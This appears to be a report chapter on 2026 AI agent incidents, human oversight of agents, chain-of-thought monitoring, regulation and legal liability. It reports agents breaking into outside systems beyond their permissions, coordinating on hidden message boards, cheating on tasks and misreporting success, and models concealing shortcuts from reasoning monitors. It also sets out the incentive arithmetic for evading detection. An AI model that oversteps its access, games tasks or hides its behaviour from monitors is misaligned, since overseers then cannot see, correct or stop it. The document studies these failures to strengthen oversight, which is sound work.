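Before the July break-in, METR had investigated whether something like this could happen. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, METR studied agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used them. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without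 people knowing.

According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a machine-generated summary, METR analysed 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour, in which agents acted against their developers' intentions. It also reports that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating, and that companies' monitoring systems caught more than 80% of bad behaviour, though only in artificial scenarios.

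METR sorted the incidents by how far the agent overreached and how far it deceived people. An incident can involve much of one and little of the other. An agent that cheats on a coding task and reports success may stay within its permissions while misleading its user. The Anthropic models that broke into other organisations overreached badly, but Anthropic found no attempt to hide the evidence. A rogue deployment would require a good deal of both, because agents would have to take resources nobody gave them and keep people from finding out. The false police tip is hard to classify because it misled the police but not the company running the test.

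METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have sustained one against active investigation.

The events at OpenAI fit this conclusion fairly well, although they don't amount to a full rogue deployment. OpenAI's staff had started every run and could stop it, but they didn't know what the agents were doing. The first message board lasted more than seven weeks. OpenAI began investigating the agents' activity on 19 July and quickly shut it down.

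However, the condition about active investigation is hard to meet, because a company can only investigate what it has noticed. OpenAI's engineers investigated on 5 July, but they were dealing with an outage and exposed credentials. They wiped the board without recognising what it was, and the agents soon replaced it. A catch rate of 80% also only helps if the monitors are running. OpenAI had monitors that would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running them on these tests.

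### The objection to "rogue models"

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, researchers known for criticising the AI industry, object to calling these models "rogue". They argue that the word hides weak security and the responsibility of the companies that built and ran the systems. Saying that a model "escaped" makes the model sound at fault, rather than the company that left a test connected to the internet.

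*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) attributes the incidents to faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. Much of the evidence supports this view. People at OpenAI saw warning signs about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems with basic techniques, through a connection that should not have existed. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend).

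Anthropic later changed its mind, and by the end of August its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both operational security and the models' behaviour. In September Anthropic reported that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so researchers restarted the run from various points and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

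Anthropic then ran several models through a simulated version of the test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Every model faced the same environment with the same security weaknesses, so those weaknesses can't explain the difference. One problem with the test is that the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

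The best reply to Gebru and Bender is therefore that security failures gave the models an opportunity, but training affected what they did with it. The companies are still responsible, because they also trained the models. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one of the research model's training runs and that the training had reinforced it.

The distinction also matters for prevention. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated, which supports Thallam's argument. But isolation is only an option for tests, because an agent that shops or answers email has to be connected to other people's systems. Its deployer also has to rely on the agent not to use what it can reach but has no permission to use.

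Gebru and Bender are right to object to the word "rogue", which suggests a machine with plans of its own. Anthropic found no sign that the agents in its incidents had any goal beyond the assigned task. "Unauthorised" is more accurate, and it raises the question of who should have set and enforced the limits.

### Incident reporting in the United States

The companies chose when to make most of these disclosures. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) point out that AI companies still decide what, when and how to report, and that governments are demanding change.

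The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump set up to oversee advanced AI, responded to Anthropic's October disclosure the same day. It said that companies "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and repair any harm. The task force called this "not optional", but Curi and colleagues note that it didn't explain how the government would enforce the requirement or what the penalties would be. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it is also unclear who would have to pay for the harm.

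The Force's first formal meeting, on 15 October, began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, will build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Hoefer reports that, the day after the meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

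In November the Force took a softer approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the Force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. This makes sense if companies would otherwise hide them. Suppose a company faces a $10 million penalty if it reports an incident, and a $50 million penalty if it hides the incident and is found out. If the chance of discovery is 10%, hiding the incident costs $5 million on average, which is less than the penalty for reporting it. Regulators could make reporting cheaper than hiding by cutting the penalty for reporting to below $5 million, or by raising the chance of discovery above 20%. The chance of discovery may well be low, given that the organisations Anthropic first contacted had noticed nothing.

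Reporting rules also need a threshold, and incidents can easily fall below the present ones. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* cites state officials as saying that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet California's threshold for mandatory reporting. A rule based on harm caused would also not have covered the most useful warning of the year, which came in late May, when OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission and were leaving each other messages but had not yet broken into Hugging Face. A duty to report such near misses would have produced more reports, many of them trivial, but one of those reports might have prompted an investigation six weeks earlier.

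### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has stronger legal tools. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with a global turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover.

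OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. GovAI criticises the EU's rules because they don't require an independent investigation after an incident is reported. The Commission may now investigate anyway. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December.

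The companies' main defence may be that the Act doesn't apply. It excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the tests in which the incidents happened, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear whether a test counts as real-world if it was supposed to stay inside a laboratory but reached another company's servers.

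Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Whether they are could depend on which models are involved. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, took part in the July activity, and the exclusion from reporting is harder to claim for a released model. If only the unreleased research model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting the incident, even though that model did most of the damage.

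## Human oversight of agents

Human oversight is people's ability to approve, watch and stop what an agent does, and to reconstruct it afterwards. A company can have some of these abilities and lack others. During the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff could have stopped every run, but for days they didn't know that any of them needed stopping.

### Four functions

| Function | Information the overseer needs | Time | Authority |
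|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | The exact action, what it will change, and whether anyone can undo it | The agent waits until the person decides | To refuse or change the action |
| Monitoring during the work | The agent's actions and their results, and what its task permits | Less time than the harm takes to happen | To see all of the agent's activity and raise an alarm |
| Interruption | Which agents are running, including any workers they have started, and what they can access | Seconds or minutes | To stop the work and withdraw access at once |
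| Reconstruction afterwards | A record linking each action to an agent, a user and a permission | Days or weeks, so the records must last that long | To obtain records from other teams and companies |

Suppose an agent that pays a company's suppliers asks a person to approve a payment of £8,000. The request is little use unless it includes the invoice and a warning that the supplier's bank details changed last week.

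Monitoring avoids making the agent wait, but someone has to respond quickly to alarms. If the agent acts every five seconds, the monitor takes a minute to raise an alarm and a person takes another ten minutes to respond, the agent takes 132 further actions in the meantime. Pausing the agent automatically at each alarm would cut this to 12, but every false alarm would stop legitimate work.

Stopping an agent halfway through a batch of supplier payments could leave some suppliers paid and the accounts out of date, so the person who stops it also has to know how far it got. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) warned that stopping an agent may also require stopping every sub-agent it has started, and that nobody had a method for detecting when an agent had created one.

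Reconstructing what an agent did comes too late to prevent the first harm, but it can reveal problems that no single action shows. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens CVs, interviews candidates and makes the final hiring decisions. Each rejection might look reasonable, and a bias might become visible only when someone compares thousands of them.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

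A "human in the loop" is a person who must approve an agent's important actions. This makes the agent safe only if the person sees the relevant facts, understands them, has time to consider them and is free to refuse.

An approval request usually contains the proposed action and the agent's own explanation. If the agent has misread an invoice, its explanation will probably repeat the mistake, so the person approving the action needs another source of information. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The incident is a good argument for keeping people involved, but they could find the error only because they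 had other systems to check the faulty one against.

An agent's work is hardest for people to understand where agents are most useful. For example, someone who asks an agent for legal help because a lawyer is too expensive is poorly equipped to notice a legal mistake. People also become worse at catching agents' mistakes as agents improve and make fewer of them. Mitchell and colleagues write that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is correct most of the time. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) calls automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, a bigger concern as agents become more capable, and warns that employees may lose their own skills.

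People can quickly run out of time to review what agents do. In August, OpenAI's researchers each had about 25 hours of agent time to supervise per working day. If an agent took one important action every ten minutes of running time, a researcher would have 150 actions to review each day, and spending five minutes on each would take twelve and a half hours.

An overseer's freedom to refuse approval depends on their employer. Chan and colleagues note that stopping an agent can be difficult if other systems depend on it or if the user would fall behind competitors. An employee whose manager complains about every delay but rarely about a bad approval has a strong reason to approve what the agent proposes.

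If each of the four conditions holds 90% of the time when the earlier ones do, all four hold about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Human oversight then provides real protection, but the overseer is unable to stop about a third of harmful actions.

### Why most alerts are false

Automatic monitors can reduce the number of actions a person has to review. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 9 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones, so only 9 of its 109 alerts are real. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

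P(harmful | alert) = (0.90 × 0.001) / (0.90 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.083

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| The monitor catches 99% of harmful actions | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| The monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Only 1 action in 10,000 is harmful | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |

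Reducing false alarms raises the share of alerts that are correct far more than catching more of the harmful actions does. If a company's agent is safe, nearly all its alerts will be false even if the monitor is good (last row).

The monitor is still worth having because reviewing the 109 alerts for five minutes each takes nine hours, while reviewing all 10,000 actions for even one minute each would take 167. The weak point is the reviewer, who could dismiss every alert without reading it and be right 92% of the time. If boredom makes the reviewer miss a third of the real alerts, 4 of the 10 harmful actions go ahead, 3 because the reviewer dismissed them and 1 because the monitor never flagged it.

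The same problem, often called approval fatigue, affects people who approve actions in advance. Claude Code's users approved 97% of requests before Anthropic changed the default. The usual proposal is that people review only the actions they can't undo. IMDA considers continuous oversight of every task impractical at scale and recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an agent deletes a database or makes a payment above a set amount.

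Requiring approval only for actions that look irreversible reduces the reviewer's work considerably. About 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's data looked irreversible, which would be 80 of the 10,000. But if half of the harmful actions are among those 80, only 6% of the approval requests concern a harmful action, so the job is about as monotonous as reading the monitor's alerts. The advantages are that the agent waits for an answer and the reviewer concentrates on the mistakes that would do the most damage.

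Some harmful actions also don't look irreversible. Opening a file doesn't change it, but if doing so discloses a trade secret, nobody can undo the disclosure. Mitchell and colleagues warn that steps which seem safe separately can be harmful together, and a checkpoint that examines one step at a time will miss these combinations. Companies therefore need to monitor the other 9,920 actions as well.

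IMDA also recommends auditing the reviewers, including by tracking how often they override the agent and how fast they respond. A person who approves a ten-page contract in three seconds hasn't read it. The override rate is harder to interpret, because a reviewer who never refuses may be careless or may have an excellent agent. A company could tell which by adding some test requests that a careful person would refuse and counting how many the reviewer approves.

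### Identifiers, logs, permissions and shutdown

Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, which show other people and systems that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. An image could carry the identifier as a watermark, and a request to a website could carry it in the header. A bank could then refuse requests from agents that don't meet its security standards. The identifier could also lead to an "agent card" listing the agent's goal, permissions and past incidents, along with the people and firms responsible for it. If a regulator received complaints about an agent running a financial scam, it could use the transactions to find the agent's card, then ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

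Activity logs record an agent's inputs and actions. They can range from brief summaries to a full record of every action, and Chan and colleagues think the detail should increase with the risk. In principle, logs could make agents easier to investigate than people. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring, but that developers can build them to keep detailed records automatically, which few employees do.

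The records also have to be kept long enough for investigators to use them. When Chan and colleagues wrote, some cloud providers offered business customers a service without logs, and Google's version kept logs for only 72 hours. OpenAI's agents had been using their first message board for more than seven weeks when engineers erased it, so an investigator with three days of logs would have seen almost nothing of how it began.

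Longer and more detailed logs intrude more on privacy. If an agent handles someone's email, shopping and medical appointments, its log records much of that person's private life. Chan and colleagues suggest giving investigators only as much detail as they need. A regulator studying how many agents trade shares could work from totals, while one investigating a fraud might need names and would have to justify the request. Live monitoring can be less intrusive, since a filter can block an action without storing anything, but investigators then have no record from which to reconstruct what happened.

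These measures work best when a company runs the agent for its users, because the company can already see all of the agent's inputs and outputs. They are much weaker for agents that people download and run on computers they control. Cloud providers could notice very large deployments of these agents, but small ones look like any other customer's activity.

Scoped permissions limit an agent to the access its task needs. IMDA distinguishes between agents confined to a sealed test environment, those that can reach a company's internal systems and those that can reach outside services. It also separates permission to read data from permission to change it. An agent that prepares payments can be allowed to read invoices and draft transfers but not to send money. This protection doesn't depend on anyone recognising a harmful action, so false alarms and tired reviewers don't weaken it. However,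 someone must set the permissions correctly, and a general-purpose agent that controls a web browser can do almost anything its user can do there.

A shutdown control has to cover the agent's workers and credentials as well as its main program. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises developers to verify and strengthen containment before they restart agents after an incident.

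### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Monitors read it because actions alone can be ambiguous. When a coding agent edits a test, it may be correcting a mistake in the test or making it easier to pass, and the reasoning often makes clear which. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, published in March 2025, used one language model to read another's reasoning and look for reward hacking, and found that this could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. The monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it watched, o3-mini. This is encouraging because a company may have only older models that it trusts to monitor a new and very capable agent.

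METR concluded in the spring of 2026 that monitoring agents by reading their chains of thought was likely to work at the four companies it studied, because the companies' best models couldn't do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. It also tested the monitors at Anthropic by having a researcher act as a misbehaving agent for several weeks. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, the human equivalent of a chain of thought.

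Overseeing an agent by reading its written reasoning fails if that reasoning stops reflecting what the model is doing, and training can cause this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

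Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more of the results from Google's safety report. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If those signs track the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, while the number it left out rose from 11 to 46.

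This was one small run, and the model never became a product. But in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The OpenAI researchers had similarly found in 2025 that light training against a monitor of the reasoning improved their agents, but heavier training taught the agents to hide their intentions. Google cites its own result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, even though this gives up an obvious way to discourage bad plans.

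Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that the problem is more general. Suppose training gives an agent a reward R for completing a task and a penalty P when a monitor detects a broken rule. The agent completes the task with probability p if it follows the rules and q if it breaks them, and the monitor detects violations with probability d. Breaking the rules then pays whenever:

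(q − p) × R > d × P

An agent might receive 10 points for success and lose 8 if a monitor detects that it broke the rules. If it succeeds 20% of the time within the rules and 80% of the time outside them, breaking the rules raises its expected reward by 6 points, and the expected penalty is 8 points times the detection rate. Training therefore favours obedience if the monitor detects more than 75% of violations, and violations if it detects fewer. Because the agent keeps the full reward when a violation goes undetected, further training can also make violations harder to detect, which lowers the detection rate towards 75%.

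A larger penalty or a better monitor would help in this example, but Baum thinks either would only prolong a contest that developers must win every time if agents can cause major harm. Google's comparison run is somewhat encouraging because the model's reasoning stayed about as open when it wasn't penalized. A developer can therefore keep one monitor out of training and use it only to observe the model. The model would still have an incentive to break rules, but training wouldn't directly reward it for hiding violations from that monitor.

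New model designs may be a bigger threat to the method. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which lets it do some reasoning outside the usual written steps. METR's conclusion in the spring depended on models being unable to do this at length. If Astra can, that conclusion may not apply to it, and monitors will have to rely more on what the agent does. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that such monitoring can fail, because the reasoning is sometimes the main clue that anything is wrong.

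### What the rules ask for

| Text | Applies to | Main demands on oversight | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | People can understand, override and stop the system | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Limited permissions, approval at important steps, audits of reviewers | Guidance |
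| US agencies' key practices | Mainly organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Monitoring, evidence, shutdown, containment before restarting | Voluntary |
| Microsoft's draft code | Microsoft's own models | Models accept shutdown and don't work around rules | Draft |

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the only one of these with legal force. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the system's risks and autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together the two articles cover most of what an overseer needs, but neither mentions time, which overseers of agents often lack.

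The rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay is meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that explain how to comply.

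Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight, will apply only to high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. It should cover an agent that rejects job applicants, but not most agents that write code or book travel. It is also better suited to systems that make recommendations than to agents that take hundreds of actions, because a person can disregard a recommendation but may be unable to recall an email the agent has already sent.

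Singapore's framework deals specifically with agents and gives more practical advice than Article 14 of the EU AI Act. IMDA revised the framework in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, and it includes case studies from firms such as the bank OCBC. Compliance is voluntary, but a company that follows the framework will have decided which actions need approval and who is responsible, which Article 14 leaves fairly open.

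The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme in February to develop technical standards for agents, covering security, identity and how agents work with other systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST has also released a concept paper on identifying agents and authorising what they do, and asked the finance, health and education sectors about the obstacles they face. In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Agent identifiers need common standards because a bank can't check an identifier if every developer uses a different format.

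The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover incidents during training and testing, though they may also apply to deployers. They define a control incident as significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's explicit or implicit policies or controls. Including implicit policies is sensible because it covers cases such as the false police tip. The definition excludes cases where an attacker directed the agent.

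THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that Microsoft's draft code, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing the task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules. OpenAI's agents would have given up on the impossible tests in July if they had behaved this way. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Writing the rule is also much easier than training a model to follow it in every situation. Baum warns that a model able to recognise alignment training may learn to follow safety rules during that training and ignore them once deployed.

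### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell and colleagues, who worked at Hugging Face, argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. They sort agents into five levels according to how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the highest, which they call full autonomy, the model writes and runs new code. They consider how each level affects values such as accuracy, privacy, security and safety. Some benefits, such as efficiency, grow with autonomy, but so do most of the risks, and they find no clear benefit that requires giving up human control completely.

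Their main argument concerns the last step. At the first four levels, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may do things the developers never anticipated, including overriding the limits they set.

Mitchell and colleagues also discuss the case for full autonomy. Its supporters say it could help scientists understand human intelligence or compensate for human irrationality. They also say that artificial general intelligence, which might help with problems such as climate change and hunger, would be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even if someone builds such a system, people should keep some control over it. That seems reasonable, since none of those benefits obviously disappears if a person can switch the system off.

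A stronger objection is that writing and running code is a poor test of autonomy, since even coding agents that ask permission before every command do it. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues partly avoid this problem by defining full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". But then the constraints matter more than the code, because an agent that can write any program inside an isolated computer may be less dangerous than one that can't program but can empty the company's bank account.

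Another objection is that the argument assumes a careful overseer, when the alternative to full autonomy is often a tired person approving requests. If that person catches very little, a company might do better to drop most approvals and spend the money on tighter permissions and monitoring. Mitchell and colleagues could accept this, because people would still set the limits and be able to stop the agent. They ask for reliable override systems and clear boundaries, which don't require approval of every step.

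Mitchell and colleagues worried that agents could override their constraints, and called for new methods of verifying that they can't. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this worry, since OpenAI's agents were nominally only partly autonomous. A limit therefore counts as human control only if it holds against the particular agent, and developers have to test this again for each more capable model. Until the verification methods exist, there is a good case against giving highly capable agents access to systems where a failed constraint would cause serious and irreversible harm, even if a ban on every agent that writes its own code would go too far.

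## Who is liable when an agent causes harm

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, such as an estate agent. An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it has no money to pay damages. When it causes harm, the victim has to recover the loss from the developer, deployer or user, or else bear it.

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay if its delivery driver carelessly hits a pedestrian while working, even if it trained and supervised the driver perfectly. This liability depends on the driver having committed a legal wrong. Software can't commit one, so the victim of an AI agent usually has to prove a fault in what a company did or sold.

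### One purchase, three possible defendants

Suppose a restaurant owner (the user) asks a purchasing agent to buy 60 chairs as cheaply as possible. A software company (the deployer) runs the agent, using a model from an AI company (the developer). A furniture supplier shows its lowest prices only to large trade customers. The agent finds a flaw in the supplier's website, uses it to reach the price database, and corrupts the order records in the process. Repairs and lost sales cost the supplier $400,000. The task was lawful, and nobody asked the agent to break in.

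The supplier has five possible routes to compensation or punishment. The table follows US law.

| Route | What someone must prove | Where an agent strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The defendant broke a promise to the supplier | Software may have accepted the terms, and no person read them |
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and broke it, and this caused a foreseeable loss | Nobody has settled what care is reasonable, and many steps lie between a decision and the harm |
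| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the loss | A model may not count as a product, and it behaves differently from run to run |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | An abnormally dangerous activity caused the harm | Most agents do ordinary work |
| Hacking law | A person intentionally got into a computer without permission | No person intended the access |

### Contract and the law of agency

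The supplier's simplest claim against the restaurant owner is for breach of contract, which generally doesn't require carelessness. If the supplier's terms of use bind the owner and forbid interfering with the site, the owner is liable for a break-in they knew nothing about. Nearly every US state has a law that lets software form a contract without a person reviewing it, so the agent's click on "accept" could bind the owner. The owner's best defence is that no person had a fair chance to read the terms.

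The same uncertainty affects ordinary purchases. A US Senate bill, S. 5051, would let users appoint agents to represent them on online platforms. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill doesn't address when such an agent can legally bind its user. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, reports law professor Christoph Busch's warning that hidden instructions on a webpage could trick an agent into buying something its user had told it not to buy. In that case, the seller may be as innocent as the buyer, and one of them has to take the loss.

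In a passage quoted in TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company has to honour contracts that its human agent signs in its name, and under his proposal it would also have to honour those its AI agent signs.

The supplier probably has no contract with the software company or the AI company. The owner has a contract with the software company and could try to pass the loss on, but *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined* reports that technology agreements typically put the risk on the customer. Contract law could therefore leave the whole loss with the owner, who had the least control over the agent. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* questions whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise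 should bear such risks.

Agency law can also apply to a company that supplies the software. A US court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes the case as a preview of how vendors could face direct liability. In that theory, the legal agent is Workday, which employers had trusted with part of their hiring, and not its software.

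### Negligence and the cost of precautions

Negligence is the most natural claim against the software company, since it doesn't require a contract. The supplier has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. US courts sometimes use a test from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Under this test, leaving out a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

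Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it reduces the chance of harm, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose the software company could have taken two precautions, and that without them the agent had a 10% chance each year of causing a break-in that did $400,000 of harm.

| Precaution | Annual cost | Effect on the annual chance of harm | Expected loss avoided | Careless to leave it out? |
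|---|---|---|---|---|
| A filter that blocks suspicious commands to outside websites | $30,000 | Falls from 10% to 2% | $32,000 | Yes |
| Human approval of every outside request as well | $150,000 | Falls from 2% to 0.5% | $6,000 | No |

The company was negligent if it had no filter, but if it had one and the agent broke in anyway, the company took reasonable care and owes the supplier nothing.

The result depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows well. If the chance of a break-in was 5% without the filter and 1% with it, the filter reduced the expected loss by only $16,000, and the company could reasonably leave it out. An expert witness for either side could defend either set of probabilities. Companies' records will narrow the range over time. After the break-ins from test environments in 2026, a developer can hardly argue that such behaviour is unforeseeable in hacking tests,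 although it could still argue that a shopping agent is different. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that courts may consider today's accepted precautions careless once the industry settles on firmer standards.

Proving the cause is also difficult. A person reads a chatbot's draft email before deciding whether to send it, but an agent may break into a supplier's website on the ninetieth step of a purchase without anyone reviewing that step. The supplier then has to show which company's choice caused the break-in. The AI company may blame the tools that the software company connected, and the software company may blame the model. The law firm Ashurst calls this the "many hands" problem. Many US courts also refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, and they may not treat corrupted records as damage to property.

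The software company is the most likely of the three to lose a negligence case because it chose the agent's tools and permissions. The AI company could be liable if it knew that the model tended to break into systems and didn't train against this or warn its customers. The restaurant owner was probably not careless, because the owner had no easy precaution to take and little reason to expect a break-in.

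### Product liability

A company that sells a defective product can be liable to people who never bought it. The supplier could claim that the agent's design was defective, which in most US states means showing that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. It could also claim that the developer failed to warn its customers about the danger. PYMNTS reports that Florida's attorney general has already sued OpenAI under product liability and negligence theories.

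A defect is hard to identify in an agent that completes 9,999 purchases properly and breaks into a website on the next one. Newer models could help prove one. In Anthropic's simulation of its hacking test, they took severely harmful actions much less often than an older model, which suggests that a safer design is possible. But the supplier would have to show that such a design was feasible when the older model went on sale. US courts also haven't settled whether software counts as a product, especially when customers use it over the internet, and the obstacle to claims for purely financial losses applies here too. The restaurant owner has no product liability because they didn't sell the agent.

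The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would remove the doubt about whether product liability law covers software. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the federal government, state attorneys general and private parties could sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill borrows partly from the American Legislative Exchange Council's model law on product liability. The supplier, if it sued, would still have to prove a defect.

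### Strict liability for dangerous activities

For a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, a defendant has to pay for the harm caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues for treating the development of the most advanced AI in much the same way.

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Weil thinks that training and deploying the most advanced models is clearly not in common use, because so few organisations have the computing power, but expects courts to be divided on whether it meets the risk condition. One critic considers it "super unlikely"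 that advanced AI would qualify as abnormally dangerous.

Using an agent to buy chairs is unlikely to meet either condition, whichever of the three defendants the supplier sues, because millions of businesses could soon use purchasing agents and the harm here was to data. A claim would be stronger against a company that runs an agent trained to break into computers, with its safeguards reduced for a test.

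The choice between negligence and strict liability affects who pays for an accident, and it can also determine whether a company uses an agent at all. Under strict liability, the software company in the example would still buy the filter, because $30,000 for the filter plus $8,000 in expected damages is less than the $40,000 in damages it would expect to pay without one. It still wouldn't pay for human approval. Suppose the agent earns the company $35,000 a year before these costs. Under negligence, the company makes $5,000 a year after buying the filter and keeps the agent running, while other people bear an expected $8,000 of harm. Under strict liability, it would lose $3,000 a year and withdraw the agent. Strict liability therefore discourages companies from using agents in ways that do more harm than good even when the company is careful.

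### Hacking law and intent

A person who did what the purchasing agent did could go to prison. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also lets some victims sue. But it applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, testified to the Senate that hacking laws are therefore poorly equipped to extend liability to agents. The purchasing agent's owner, the software company and the AI company all lacked the intent the law requires.

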